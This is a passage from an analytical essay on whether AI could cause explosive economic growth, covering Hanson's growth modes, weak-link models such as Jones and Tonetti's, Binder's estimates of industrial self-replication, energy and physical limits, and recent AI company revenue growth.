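Hanson's forecast of doublings every two weeks depends heavily on these figures, because it assumes that the next speed-up will be about as large as the last two. If farming sped up growth only 1.9-fold, as the radiocarbon dates suggest, another speed-up of that size would cut his industrial doubling time from 6.3 years to 3.4 years. The speed-up from farming to industry was 144-fold, and a repeat of it would still give 2.3 weeks. Two past values this far apart are almost no guide to the size of the next speed-up.

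Roodman's date of 2047 also depends on the ancient population estimates. If the exponent was close to zero until 1700, his model fits a permanent law to a single transition, and there is no reason to expect the acceleration to resume on schedule.

The chance of another speed-up depends less on the ancient figures than on whether we measure the gap between speed-ups in years or in doublings of output, and a better estimate for AD 1 would not settle that choice. If speed-ups come about once every 5,000 years, the chance of one in the next century is only 2%. Christiano thinks it more natural that they come after a certain amount of growth. Hanson's fit has two speed-ups in about 26 doublings of output, and growth of 3.1% a year would bring more than four further doublings in the next century. At two speed-ups per 26 doublings, the chance of another in that century is nearly 30%. Counting in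 doublings also gives much more weight to recent history, since output has doubled about eight times since 1500, slightly more than in the 11,500 years before.

Garfinkel thinks the case for expecting an explosion in growth is weaker than the smooth curve suggests. Christiano reads the long record as "maybe, maybe not", which he still considers very different from assuming that the future will resemble the last few decades. Karnofsky, in his note on Cold Takes, calls the data a reasonable but ambiguous fit to accelerating growth.

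Roodman goes further, claiming that if the smooth model has even a tiny chance of being right, the expected value of future output is infinite. The arithmetic is correct, but the infinity comes from the part of the model that Roodman does not believe. If output has any physical limit, the expected value is finite and depends on that limit.

Everyone in this dispute agrees that growth is far faster now than in the farming era. The models in which machines replace workers do not rely on the ancient figures. They depend on how many tasks machines can take over, how quickly people can build the machines, and how much the remaining human work limits the rest of the economy.

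## Whether the tasks left to people would hold growth down

Labour would stop limiting growth if machines could do every task, but it might still do so if people had to do even a few. Those few could be weak links, which are tasks essential to production that improve slowly and so limit the gain from improving the others. Charles Jones, the Stanford economist who simulated growth since 25,000 BC, thinks weak links will delay most of the gains from AI for decades. People who expect faster growth reply that machines will soon be able to do those tasks too.

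### Two tasks that cannot replace each other

Suppose a company designs and builds houses. Design makes up 10% of its costs and building 90%. Economists measure how easily one task can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. At zero, production follows a fixed recipe, and extra designs are useless without extra building. At 1 or above, enough of one task can make up for almost any shortage of the other. If *σ* is one-half and both tasks start at 1, output is

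output = 1/(0.1/design + 0.9/building).

This is a version of the CES formula that Hanson used to combine growth modes.

| Amount of design | Output | Design's share of income |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 1.05 | 5.3% |
| 10 | 1.10 | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 1.11 | 0.01% |
| Unlimited | 1.11 | 0% |

Unlimited design raises output by only 11%, while doubling the amount of building would raise it by 82%. As designs become plentiful, their price falls faster than their quantity rises, so the company spends a shrinking share of its income on them.

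In general, if a group of tasks has a share *s* of income, an unlimited supply of those tasks multiplies output by

(1/(1 − *s*))^(*σ*/(1−*σ*)).

When *σ* is one-half and *s* is small, the percentage gain roughly equals the share. Jones applies this to software, which is about 2% of the American economy, and concludes that infinite software would make Americans just 2% richer.

The result is small for software under most assumptions, but it varies enormously for larger groups of tasks. The third column of the table shows the case where cognitive work (anything a person could do remotely on a computer) earns a third of all income.

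| *σ* | Gain from unlimited software | Gain from unlimited cognitive work | The same, if freed workers do other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 11% | 66% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% | 125% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% | 406% |
| 1 | No limit | No limit | No limit |

The last column accounts for workers moving to other tasks, which the formula leaves out. If designs became free, the house company's designers could help with the building. If everyone whose work is automated is just as productive elsewhere, the exponent in the formula becomes 1/(1 − *σ*). That assumption is optimistic, since a lawyer may not be a good electrician, but the gain from automating cognitive work could be several times the usual figure even when tasks are poor substitutes for one another.

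Each of these gains happens only once. A 78% gain spread over ten years would add about 6 percentage points to annual growth during that decade, and sustaining that faster growth afterwards would require automating more tasks.

### Why Jones expects a slow acceleration

Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (*Journal of Economic Perspectives*, summer 2026) illustrates weak links with computers. A desktop computer gives its user about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but the user is nowhere near 100 million times as productive. Computers can invert a matrix (a standard calculation on a table of numbers) almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert.

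An older source of the idea is Kremer's "O-ring" theory of development, which came out in the same year as his model of population growth. According to Conversable Economist (2026), a blog by the journal's managing editor, Kremer took the name from the rubber seals that failed in the cold and destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The blog also reports an illustrative calculation by Jones, in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and output rises by 19%. The formula gives that result when *σ* is 0.2.

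Income statistics offer some evidence that *σ* is below 1. Computers' share of income in American private business rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, although companies now use vastly more computing power. The same thing happened to design in the example. But these figures come from a period when computers did a limited range of work. AI that moved into new kinds of work could earn a growing share of income even as each task it did got cheaper.

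In a related pattern called the Baumol effect, after the economist William Baumol, services that are hard to make more efficient become relatively expensive and take up a larger share of spending. Overall growth then comes to depend on the slowest parts of the economy. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* quotes an earlier paper that Jones co-wrote, on how growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

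### How much past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, try to use American history to measure the strength of weak links. In their model, either people or machines can do each task, and companies switch to machines when machines become cheaper. Machines can fully replace people within a task, but tasks are poor substitutes for one another, with *σ* set at 0.3 in the March 2026 version. They base this value on studies of how easily capital replaces labour, which mostly find elasticities between 0.3 and 0.7. The true *σ* should be lower than those estimates, because the estimates also include the effect of companies automating more tasks when wages rise.

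The data cover American private business as a whole and farming since 1950, and computers, motor vehicles, retail trade and software from 1987 to 2017. No official statistics record which tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list 100 or more essential tasks in each sector and estimate, decade by decade, how far machines had taken over each one. In private business, machines did about a third of the tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Each year they took over about 1.7% of the tasks that people still did.

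Switching a task to a machine brings no gain at first, because companies switch at the point where the two cost the same. The gain comes later, as the machine keeps improving. In private business, machines got better at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people got better at theirs. Growth in productivity is then

baseline growth + capital's share of income × machines' advantage,

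or −0.1% + 0.35 × 3.6%, which is about 1.2% a year. The baseline combines people's own improvement with everything else that affects productivity, and in this period it contributed almost nothing.

Jones and Tonetti calculated what would have happened if companies had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 while existing machines kept improving. Capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero, and at least 87% of the productivity growth in private business up to 2023 would have disappeared. In farming, the loss would have been 28%. Freezing automation in 1987 would have eliminated at least 57% of productivity growth in motor vehicles, half in retail trade and software, and 20% in computers.

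The 87% depends heavily on ChatGPT's estimates. If machines took over tasks half as fast as it reported, their minimum advantage in private business would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the method would no longer show that automation contributed much. The figure also depends on the choice of *σ*, ranging from 57% at 0.1 to 134% at 0.5. The 134% is possible only if everything other than automation was making the economy less productive.

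### The simulated future

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti added research to the model, so that automation helps produce new ideas and new ideas make more automation worthwhile. They ran two versions. The first continues the past pattern of private business. In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people.

The newest figures come from slides that Jones presented in May 2026. If the past pattern continues, growth rises from 2.0% a year to 3.0% late in the century, and incomes around 2060 are 15% higher than with steady growth. In the fast version, growth starts at 4.7% a year and reaches about 7.3% in 2030 and 13% in 2040. The March paper had 6.1% and 9.6% for those two years. Even at 13% a year, output takes more than five years to double. In the March paper, income in the fast version becomes infinite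 just before 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks.

The fast version is more of an outer limit than a forecast. It assumes that the whole economy matches the computer industry's record from the first year, so growth starts at more than twice the American economy's long-run rate of 2%.

Long-run growth depends on whether machines can take over the last few tasks. If they eventually do, growth explodes. If people must always do 3% of all tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people get better at their work. With *σ* at 0.3, even unlimited machines doing tasks worth 95% of income would multiply output by only 3.6, if nothing else changed.

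In the case between these two, the tasks left to people dwindle but never quite disappear. Growth then explodes if the feedback between automation and ideas is strong enough, which is roughly when

(people's own improvement + automation rate/(1 − *σ*))/growth rate

is above 1. For private business this is (0.5 + 1.7/0.7)/3, or just under 1. For the computer industry, with an automation rate of 4%, it is about 2. Raising *σ* from 0.3 to 0.35, or the private-business automation rate from 1.7% to 1.8%, would push the first result above 1. No one knows either number that precisely, so the model cannot show whether the slow path eventually explodes.

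The model does give fairly stable results for the next few decades. In the January version, Jones and Tonetti still set *σ* at 0.5, and the feedback was well above 1, but an explosion would have taken about 178 years. Projected output in 2060 was 19% above trend, close to the more recent results. They refit the model to the historical data for each version, which offsets part of the effect of changing *σ*. The speed at which machines improve affects the near-term results far more than *σ* does.

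### How soon machines could do the last tasks

Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) accepts much of the model but expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. It argues that *σ* stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour, so the outcome depends on when general-purpose robots arrive. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people may do for several more decades include caring for a dementia patient through a confused night, rewiring an old building and running a kindergarten class. Bayesian Investor expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires.

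The logic is sound, and the disagreement is about timing. Bayesian Investor cites measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, which show that AI can complete increasingly long tasks, and assumes that physical work will follow the same pattern. This is weak evidence about physical work, because the tests mostly involve work on computers. Jones cites self-driving cars, which have taken more than twenty years since a well-known contest for driverless vehicles in 2005. This is also weak evidence, because it is a single example and the systems that competed then could not learn new kinds of work as current AI can.

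In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) argues that the model contains nothing specific to AI. It has a single stock of ideas, which improves machines for every task at once, but in practice a task that holds back the others becomes expensive, so companies have a strong reason to direct research at automating it. A single stock also cannot represent AI that improves itself faster than it improves other things. The numbers that describe research come from decades when people did nearly all of it, so they may change if AI makes old discoveries easier to find and combine.

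Coey also suggests adding digital workers to the model, with numbers that grow with investment in AI. This may change less than it appears, because anything that does a whole task without a person already counts as a machine in the model. Digital workers would make a difference if companies could expand them much faster than ordinary capital, or use the same system for many tasks. Another suggestion is to let people and machines work together on the same task, so that better machines make people more productive at the weak links. Coey admits that such extensions are much easier to propose than to build, and does not calculate how much faster growth would be.

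### A model with weak links and explosive growth

The research group Epoch AI built an alternative model, called GATE, which links investment in computing to the share of tasks that AI can do. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth in GATE can exceed 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% a year requires AI that can do 50% to 70% of tasks. They had expected the Baumol effect to hold growth down more than it did in the model.

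GATE also has weak links, though their effect is weaker at its default setting, where *σ* is about 0.6. Potlogea and Ho then added three obstacles to the model: companies could not capture all the benefits of their research, investors were unsure how much AI could automate, and displaced workers could not move to other tasks. With all three, growth was still 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks and still became explosive around full automation.

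The weak-link formula allows fast growth halfway through automation. With *σ* at 0.6, an unlimited supply of the tasks that account for 30% of income would multiply output by about 2.5, if displaced workers are as productive elsewhere. At 20% growth a year, output would reach that level in five years. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, list automating many tasks in a short period as one of three routes to explosive growth. Growth can continue at that pace only if machines keep taking over more tasks. This is guaranteed in GATE because the model assumes that any task can be automated with enough computing power and innovation, as Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* explains.

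The default simulation also makes predictions that its builders reject. It predicts growth of 23% a year in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely, and implies that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025. They add that it omits robotics and the time companies need to adopt new technology, but also general productivity growth. GATE is therefore unreliable about when very fast growth would happen, but useful for showing that weak links need not prevent it. Davidson and colleagues' model of linked research sectors also suggests that weak links need not prevent very fast growth.

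### Whether the elasticity is really so low

A low *σ* means that two inputs replace each other poorly. If one then becomes millions of times more plentiful, the scarce one should become a hard limit and take nearly all the income. In a discussion under *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a reader objects that the ratio of computing power to labour has varied by many orders of magnitude without this happening. The reply accepts the point and concludes that a simple CES formula for those two inputs would need a *σ* above about 0.8. At that value, unlimited cognitive work would make the economy about five times as large. But the objection concerns AI research, and substitution may be harder in the economy as a whole.

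Jones and Tonetti can answer that capital's share stayed steady because automation moved machines into new tasks while improvements made them cheaper to use in the old ones. This explanation fits the record, but it requires the two trends to have offset each other by coincidence.

*σ* can also change as automation spreads. Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI has argued that remote work can easily replace other work, so a huge supply of AI remote workers would greatly increase output. *Comment on Barnett (2025)* divides the economy into two kinds of company that use different mixtures of remote and other work. As remote work becomes abundant, the overall elasticity can fall from a high value to below 1, and growth slows sharply. An elasticity measured early in automation could therefore differ greatly from the elasticity near its end.

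History cannot settle the question, because people have always done some of the essential tasks. Jones and Tonetti fitted their model to the share of tasks that machines did between 1950 and 2023, but the data do not show whether the last few tasks are impossible for machines or only difficult. They chose three illustrative values for the share of tasks that will never be automated.

### What income shares could show

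In the model, capital's share of income behaves differently in each case.

| Future of human tasks | Capital's share of income | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Machines take over all of them | Rises to 100% | Explodes |
| People always do a few | Eventually falls to zero | Falls to 0.5% a year |
| They dwindle but never disappear | Stays near 38% | Keeps rising for at least several decades |

Capital's share falls to zero in the second case because machines become so plentiful that they bring in almost no income, and all income goes to the people doing the remaining tasks. In the first case, machines can also do those tasks, so people have nothing scarce left to sell.

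Capital's share of income falls when machines get better at tasks they already do, and rises when they move into new tasks. Between 1950 and 2000, the share of tasks done by machines in American private business rose from 33% to 72%, but capital's share of income hardly changed, going from 35% to 33%. By 2023, capital's share had reached 42%.

*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) finds that when tasks are poor substitutes for one another, the spread of automation can outweigh the Baumol effect and raise capital's share of income. A rising capital share would not by itself prove the optimists right, because it could be either the start of full automation or a long stage on the way to a limit.

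Following the income from tasks that AI has already taken over would be more informative. If weak links dominate, spending on those tasks should shrink as a share of the economy, as spending on computers did, while pay rises for people who do the remaining tasks. Jones gives the example of radiologists, for whom reading scans is only part of the job. They are more numerous and better paid than in 2016, when the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training them. If AI is taking over the last tasks too, its total share of income should keep rising despite falling prices, and pay should start to fall even in jobs where people had been doing the parts that machines could not.

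Growth could test the fast simulation sooner, because by 2030 annual growth in that simulation is about five percentage points higher than in the slow one. Slow growth in 2030 would not rule out a later explosion, because in the slow simulation growth is almost the same for the next 75 years whether machines eventually take over every task or people keep a few forever.

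## Whether factories, energy and materials could double in weeks

Hanson's growth modes suggest that world output might double every two weeks. For that to happen, the economy would have to double its machines, factories and power plants just as fast, using only what it already produces. Its maximum growth rate depends on the capital reproduction time, which is how long capital takes to produce output worth as much as itself.

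If people reinvested all output and nothing wore out, the growth rate would equal yearly output divided by capital. The world's capital is worth roughly three years of output, so it would grow by a third each year, and output would double in about two years. For output to double every two weeks, capital would have to produce its own value in output in about 20 days, 54 times as fast as it does today. If people consumed half of what they produced, it would have to do so in about ten days.

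Today people reinvest about a quarter of output, which adds 8% a year to the capital stock. If 5% wears out, capital grows by 3%, about as fast as world output does now.

### The case for fast reproduction

In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, Hanson argues that growth is limited by a shortage of workers rather than by how fast machines can be made. He estimates that factories can usually double physical capital in a few weeks to a few months. If machines could replace nearly all factory workers, he thinks the economy might double every month or so.

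*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the problems that very fast AI progress could create, considers an economy that can expand without human labor. Automated mines, factories and power plants would make the parts for more mines, factories and power plants, along with the robots that do the work and the chips that control them. The paper estimates that, at today's manufacturing speeds, output could double every few years or even months. It suggests that at the fastest rate of growth, output might double in days or weeks.

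The estimate in years comes from construction times. New power plants and high-tech factories take one to three years to build. If automated factories could copy themselves in two years, and three-quarters of them were used for this, their number would double every two and a half years.

The estimate in months comes from the price of robots. A $100,000 robot working almost around the clock could replace about five people who each work 40 hours a week for $50,000 a year. After $25,000 in annual running costs, it would pay for itself in less than six months. But its earnings can buy a second robot only if a factory has the spare capacity to build one. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* reports that a shortage of high-precision reducers, a type of gearbox, currently limits production of humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year. That is about 30 times current output, or five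 doublings. If output doubled every two weeks, it would reach that limit in ten weeks.

The estimate in days or weeks is based on how fast living things grow. A population of fruit flies, which have brains, digestion and limbs, can double its total mass in less than a week under ideal conditions. Duckweed, a floating plant, takes less than two days, and the bacterium *Vibrio natriegens* takes less than ten minutes. A reader of Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* suggests breeding something like fruit flies, then merging them through a kind of metamorphosis into large biological robots that could build ordinary factories.

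Organisms show that complicated things can copy themselves in days, but they are weak evidence that steelworks could do the same. Flies eat food that plants have already made, and bacteria grow fastest only in a rich broth. No organism keeps up such growth for long. One gram of *Vibrio natriegens* doubling every ten minutes would outweigh the Earth in under 16 hours.

### How fast today's industry could copy itself

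In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) estimated growth from official American input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. He assumed that machines do all the work and that production methods otherwise stay as they were in 2017. Physical output would then double about once a year, or every 20 months if people reinvested only half of it. Without fossil fuels, the doubling time would be closer to two years.

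The result is faster than the simple two-year estimate partly because an economy built only for growth would need no shops or restaurants and would run its machines for longer hours. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, the first of four technical posts behind the article, allows for construction delays and poorer ores. With those included, output would double in 14 months if factories ran at emergency capacity, or in nine if every plant ran every hour of the week. Forethought's estimate for full automation is similar, according to the post.

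Single industries can be much faster. The table, from *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, shows how long each industry would need to make enough of its own product to supply a second copy of itself. For steel, that means all the steel in the new mills and in everything that goes into them.

| Industry | Time to supply its own copy |
|---|---|
| Computing | 10 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days |
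| Machine shops | 19 days |
| Machine tools | 29 days |
| Electricity, current sources | 30 days |
| Oil and gas | 41 days |
| Electricity, solar | 1.6 years |

Hanson's range of weeks to months is therefore realistic for many industries individually. But a new machine shop also needs a building, electricity and steel, and the capital that makes all of these has to grow too. On the same assumptions, the whole economy doubles in seven months with current energy sources and in 17 months with solar power. Even free energy would cut the seven months only to about five and a half.

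In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, Binder looks for ways to expand industry faster with technology that already exists or once did. Offices and driver's cabs would be unnecessary. Machines could be cheaper and wear out sooner, since a machine that lasts 30 years is a poor investment when output doubles every year. Some old methods would also become attractive again if robots made labour cheap. A 1947 steel mill, for example, used more workers and less machinery than a modern one. His central estimate is a doubling time of four to eight months, and he doubts existing methods could go much faster.

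These speeds apply to an economy already reorganized for growth. Binder expects the first doubling of total production to take several years, because the present economy has few robots and too few of the tools that make them. Electricity would take about four years to double and another two to double again.

The tables may also hide bottlenecks inside broad industries. A reader of Part 1 argues that advanced chips could limit growth, if not at the first doubling then perhaps after the fourth, because their supply chain is complex and slow to expand. Binder replies that chips are a small share of the capital required and that people could build more chip factories to make up for the delays, but he admits he has not studied chips in detail.

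### Waiting for construction

Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, which Binder treats as current best practice. Most factories take one to two years to build. Such delays matter little when the economy grows by 3% a year, but they become decisive when it doubles in weeks, because the materials in an unfinished building could otherwise have been producing more capital.

Binder describes the effect with a simple equation. If capital produces *a* times its own value each year, and new capital starts work after a delay of *L* years, the growth rate *g* satisfies

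*g* = *a*·*e*^(−*gL*).

The table applies the equation to capital that could reproduce itself in 20 days.

| Delay before new capital starts work | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| None | 2 weeks |
| 2 weeks | 3 weeks |
| 3 months | 7 weeks |
| 1 year | 17 weeks |

Keeping a two-week doubling time despite delays is much harder. Every two weeks of waiting halves the time in which capital must produce its own value. In a factory that takes 168 days to build, materials wait about 84 days on average, or six doubling times, so the factory would have to produce its own value in less than eight hours.

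Binder thinks robots working day and night could shorten construction to between three and six months, but concrete still has to harden and furnace linings have to cure. Doubling every two weeks would need equipment unlike today's factories, probably much smaller and lighter. An engineer commenting on Part 3 estimates a doubling time of five weeks for machine shops a fifth of the normal size, since many processes run faster at smaller scales. Other processes, such as heating materials in ovens, don't scale the same way. The small machines would also eventually have to make full-sized goods.

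### Repaying the energy in a solar panel

Large installations of today's silicon solar panels take about a year to generate as much energy as their production required. If all their electricity went into making more panels, solar capacity would double in about eight months at best.

In Part 4, Binder designs a system that takes much less time to generate the energy used to make it. The panels are thin plastic film that robots unroll on the ground, and they last one year instead of 25. With batteries for the night and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, the system takes about ten days to generate that energy. Including the energy and time needed to build the factories gives a doubling time of 16 days. Other versions, with shorter lines or no batteries, take between nine and 23 days. Even if each step in the supply chain waited twelve days for transport, the doubling time would stay between ten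 days and a month.

Energy therefore doesn't rule out doublings in weeks, but nobody has built such a system. It relies on a type of solar cell not yet used on a large scale and on a battery catalyst that has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests. The vehicles for final delivery would take 38 days to make up for the energy used to build them, compared with about two years for today's trucking industry. The calculation also leaves out chips and robots, which Binder thinks might be harder to make quickly. It sets a lower limit on the doubling time of energy supply, and the rest of the economy could take longer to double.

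He also considers whether anything could double faster. Algae can double every few hours, but they cannot generate electricity or carry energy over long distances. Machines built molecule by molecule would still need batteries and power lines unless they did all their work on site. If they did, he cannot rule out doublings every several days.

### Metals and oil

Materials might run short because there is too little in the ground or because mines can't expand quickly enough.

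Total supply looks sufficient for several doublings of the economy. Miners have extracted about 800 million tonnes of copper, and Part 1 cites estimates of five to six billion tonnes in total resources, including undiscovered deposits. As the best ores run out, the machinery needed to mine a tonne of copper would roughly triple by the time the economy was ten times its present size. Since mining is only about 1% of output, this would slow overall growth very little. Aluminium can also replace copper in most wiring, at half the weight for the same current. Oil is scarcer, and building an economy four times as large would use up most of what remains.

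A much larger solar network would need more copper than that. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calculates that raising energy use a hundredfold with solar plants like today's would take 20 billion tonnes, about three times known and suspected deposits. The Earth's crust contains far more, but most of it is scattered through ordinary rock. Part 1 reports that extracting copper from such rock would take an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

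Binder's thin panels need far less copper, but they would use up known reserves of caesium and iodine at around 100 terawatts, only five times current energy use. Seawater could supply iodine, and he thinks designs without caesium should be possible.

Speed is the harder problem. Reaching 1,000 terawatts with Binder's system would take about 880 million tonnes of copper, or 38 years of mining at the current rate. If energy use doubled every two weeks, it would reach 1,000 terawatts in eleven weeks. Mines, smelters and the railways between them would have to expand as fast as everything else.

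### How many doublings the Earth and Sun allow

*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) puts world energy use at 633 exajoules a year, or about 20 terawatts. The sunlight reaching the Earth carries about 8,600 times as much power, which is 13 doublings. If output doubled every two weeks and energy use rose in step, energy use would equal all of that sunlight in half a year.

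| Limit | Multiple of current energy use | Doublings | At two weeks each | At one year each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binder's panels on all land | 300 | 8 | 4 months | 8 years |
| All sunlight reaching the Earth | 8,600 | 13 | 6 months | 13 years |
| The Sun's entire output | 19 trillion | 44 | 20 months | 44 years |

The first row is more realistic than the second for an economy confined to the Earth, because solar panels convert only part of the light. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* is more optimistic, and suggests that the sunlight on less than 2% of the oceans or deserts could raise energy use a hundredfold. Binder's panels deliver an average of about 40 watts per square metre, so they would have to cover a third of the world's land to provide that increase.

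Fusion or fission could supply energy without covering land, but nearly all of that energy ends up as heat. A hundredfold increase in energy use would warm the planet about as much as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air, and would take three months if energy use doubled every two weeks. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that waste heat would boil the oceans after about 14 doublings. They start from the temperature the Earth would have without its greenhouse effect, about −18°C, instead of the actual average of 15°C, so the real limit would come about one doubling sooner. The heat would make the planet uninhabitable long before the oceans boiled.

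The speed of light limits growth beyond the Earth. To keep growing at a rate *r*, an economy that draws on evenly spread stars must expand its radius by a fraction *r*/3 each year. The speed of light allows this only until the radius reaches 3/*r* light years. For two-week doublings, that is about a sixth of a light year, but the nearest star beyond the Sun is more than four light years away. To keep growing by reaching other stars, an economy would have to slow to roughly one doubling a year.

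Hanson expected growth to reach physical limits within decades. In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, he supposes that a growth mode with monthly or faster doublings would last only a year or so before something else changed. The energy figures are consistent with that and, based on them, such growth might last less than a year on Earth alone.

### Growth without more energy

Output can grow faster than energy use. According to Nachtrieb and Smith, energy use rose by about 2.1% a year between 1964 and 2024, while world output grew by roughly 3.5%. Each doubling of output therefore came with about 0.6 doublings of energy use. If that ratio held, energy use would match all the sunlight reaching the Earth after 21 or 22 doublings of output instead of 13. At two weeks per doubling, that would take about ten months.

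An economy made up mostly of factories might save less energy. Part 4 reports that the best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the theoretical minimum, so better methods could at most about double the metal made per unit of energy.

If energy use stopped rising, output could still grow as long as other inputs improved, but energy might become a weak link. Suppose energy accounts for 5% of costs and everything else becomes unlimited. With an elasticity of substitution of one-half, the formula for weak links allows output to rise at most 20-fold, or a little over four doublings. Only an elasticity of 1 or more would remove the limit.

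The answer also depends on what we count as output. Binder measures physical production and does not convert it into world output, because the prices of machine-made goods would collapse. Farming's share of American output fell to less than 1% even as farms became far more productive. Factories could likewise double in weeks while measured world output rose much more slowly. Conversely, a better film or medicine can be worth more without using more energy.

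The economist Bryan Caplan relied on this second possibility in a reply to Hanson on Econlib (2009). He argued that virtual worlds could keep raising living standards without more matter, and that nobody would mind if a simulation left out microscopic detail. Hanson's *Limits To Growth* answers that if the economy keeps doubling every 15 years, it will grow by a factor of 10^200 in ten thousand years. Our galaxy has about 10^70 atoms, so each atom would have to support the equivalent of 10^140 people at today's standard of living.

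Karnofsky's *This Can't Go On* makes a similar calculation with growth of only 2% a year. After 8,200 years, the economy would be 3 × 10^70 times its present size, and each atom in the galaxy would have to support several economies as large as today's. The economy would reach that size within 250 years if it doubled every year, or within 20 if it doubled every month. Karnofsky concludes that growth of a few percent a year must eventually give way to stagnation, collapse or a brief explosion.

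The calculation limits economic value only if the value one atom can support is limited. In a discussion of *This Can't Go On*, a commenter had no strong intuition about how much wellbeing digital minds could get from a given number of atoms, but nearly everyone they asked thought it unrealistic for one atom to support several world economies' worth of value. Caplan's objection is strongest here, since no law of physics limits how much people can value an experience. But his objection requires people to value what each atom provides more and more, without end, and nothing in the past few centuries of growth suggests that they would.

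Karnofsky's argument makes it very unlikely that today's growth will last ten thousand years. It gives no reason to expect faster growth first, because the economy could slow gradually and never approach these limits. If the economy began doubling every two weeks, the speed of light would confine it to roughly the solar system, which has about 10^57 atoms. In a little over seven years, there would be, on average, one present-day world economy per atom.

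## Whether a faster-growing sector is already visible

If growth comes in steps, as Hanson argues, the next growth mode should exist for some time before it speeds up total growth, as a small sector that already grows at roughly the pace the whole economy will later reach. Researchers can test this without ancient data by checking whether any small part of the economy grows much faster than the rest and keeps that pace as it gets bigger.

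Hanson suggests scientific journals as a sector that reached the industrial era's growth rate before the wider economy did. The number of journals doubled roughly every 30 years in the century before 1750, as did the number of scientific societies. From about 1750, the number of journals doubled every 15 years. World output reached a similar pace only after 1950, about two centuries later.

But Hanson picked journals already knowing what happened next. Someone in 1750 could have found other things that were growing quickly and would not have known which to count. The number of journals also doesn't measure the new mode's share of output, so it could not have shown how close that mode was to taking over.

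### A sector that doubles every year

Suppose a sector makes up 0.1% of world output and doubles every year, while everything else grows by 3%. Total growth in any year is then 3% plus 0.97 times the sector's share at the start of that year.

| Year | Sector's share at end of year | Added to total growth (percentage points) | Total growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.1 | 3.1% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 0.2 | 3.2% |
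| 3 | 0.7% | 0.4 | 3.4% |
| 4 | 1.4% | 0.7 | 3.7% |
| 5 | 2.7% | 1.4 | 4.4% |
| 6 | 5.1% | 2.6 | 5.6% |
| 7 | 9.4% | 4.9 | 7.9% |
| 8 | 17% | 9.2 | 12% |
| 9 | 28% | 16 | 19% |
| 10 | 43% | 27 | 30% |

The sector takes about seven years to reach 10% of output, and three years later total growth passes Davidson's threshold for explosive growth. In each of the first three years, the sector adds less than 0.4 percentage points to total growth, which is about how much world growth changes from one year to the next. Anyone watching only total growth would probably notice nothing until the fifth or sixth year.

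The example assumes that the sector does not affect the rest of the economy. Total growth would rise sooner if the sector made other businesses more productive, and later if it took workers and capital away from them.

A growth mode that doubled every two weeks, as in Hanson's preferred forecast, would give far less warning. A sector with one-millionth of world output, roughly the sales of a medium-sized company, would reach 10% in about eight months. Nobody can point to such a sector today, but that is evidence about little beyond the next several months.

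### How fast AI is growing

AI is the obvious candidate now, and it is about the size of the sector in the example. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, Epoch AI, 2026) cites an estimate that the whole generative AI market is approaching $200 billion a year, or around a thousandth of the world economy.

Most of that money goes to OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Both report a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Their combined run rate was $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion a year later, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by that August. Growth sped up over those three periods, as the doubling time fell from about seven months to five and then four.

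Revenue growth has since slowed. OpenAI reportedly ended November with a run rate of roughly $50 billion, about the same as two months earlier and some 20% below its target (Forlini 2026, *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*). Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

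Anthropic's revenue run rate still rose by about 14% in October, to $81 billion. But Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, points out that one strong month can inflate this number, because Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of usage fees by 13. In the filing for its share sale, the company warns that run-rate growth will slow, possibly sharply.

Adding $81 billion to OpenAI's $50 billion gives $131 billion. That is about 25% more than in August, which implies a doubling time of roughly nine months. The sum is approximate because the two companies count sales through cloud platforms differently.

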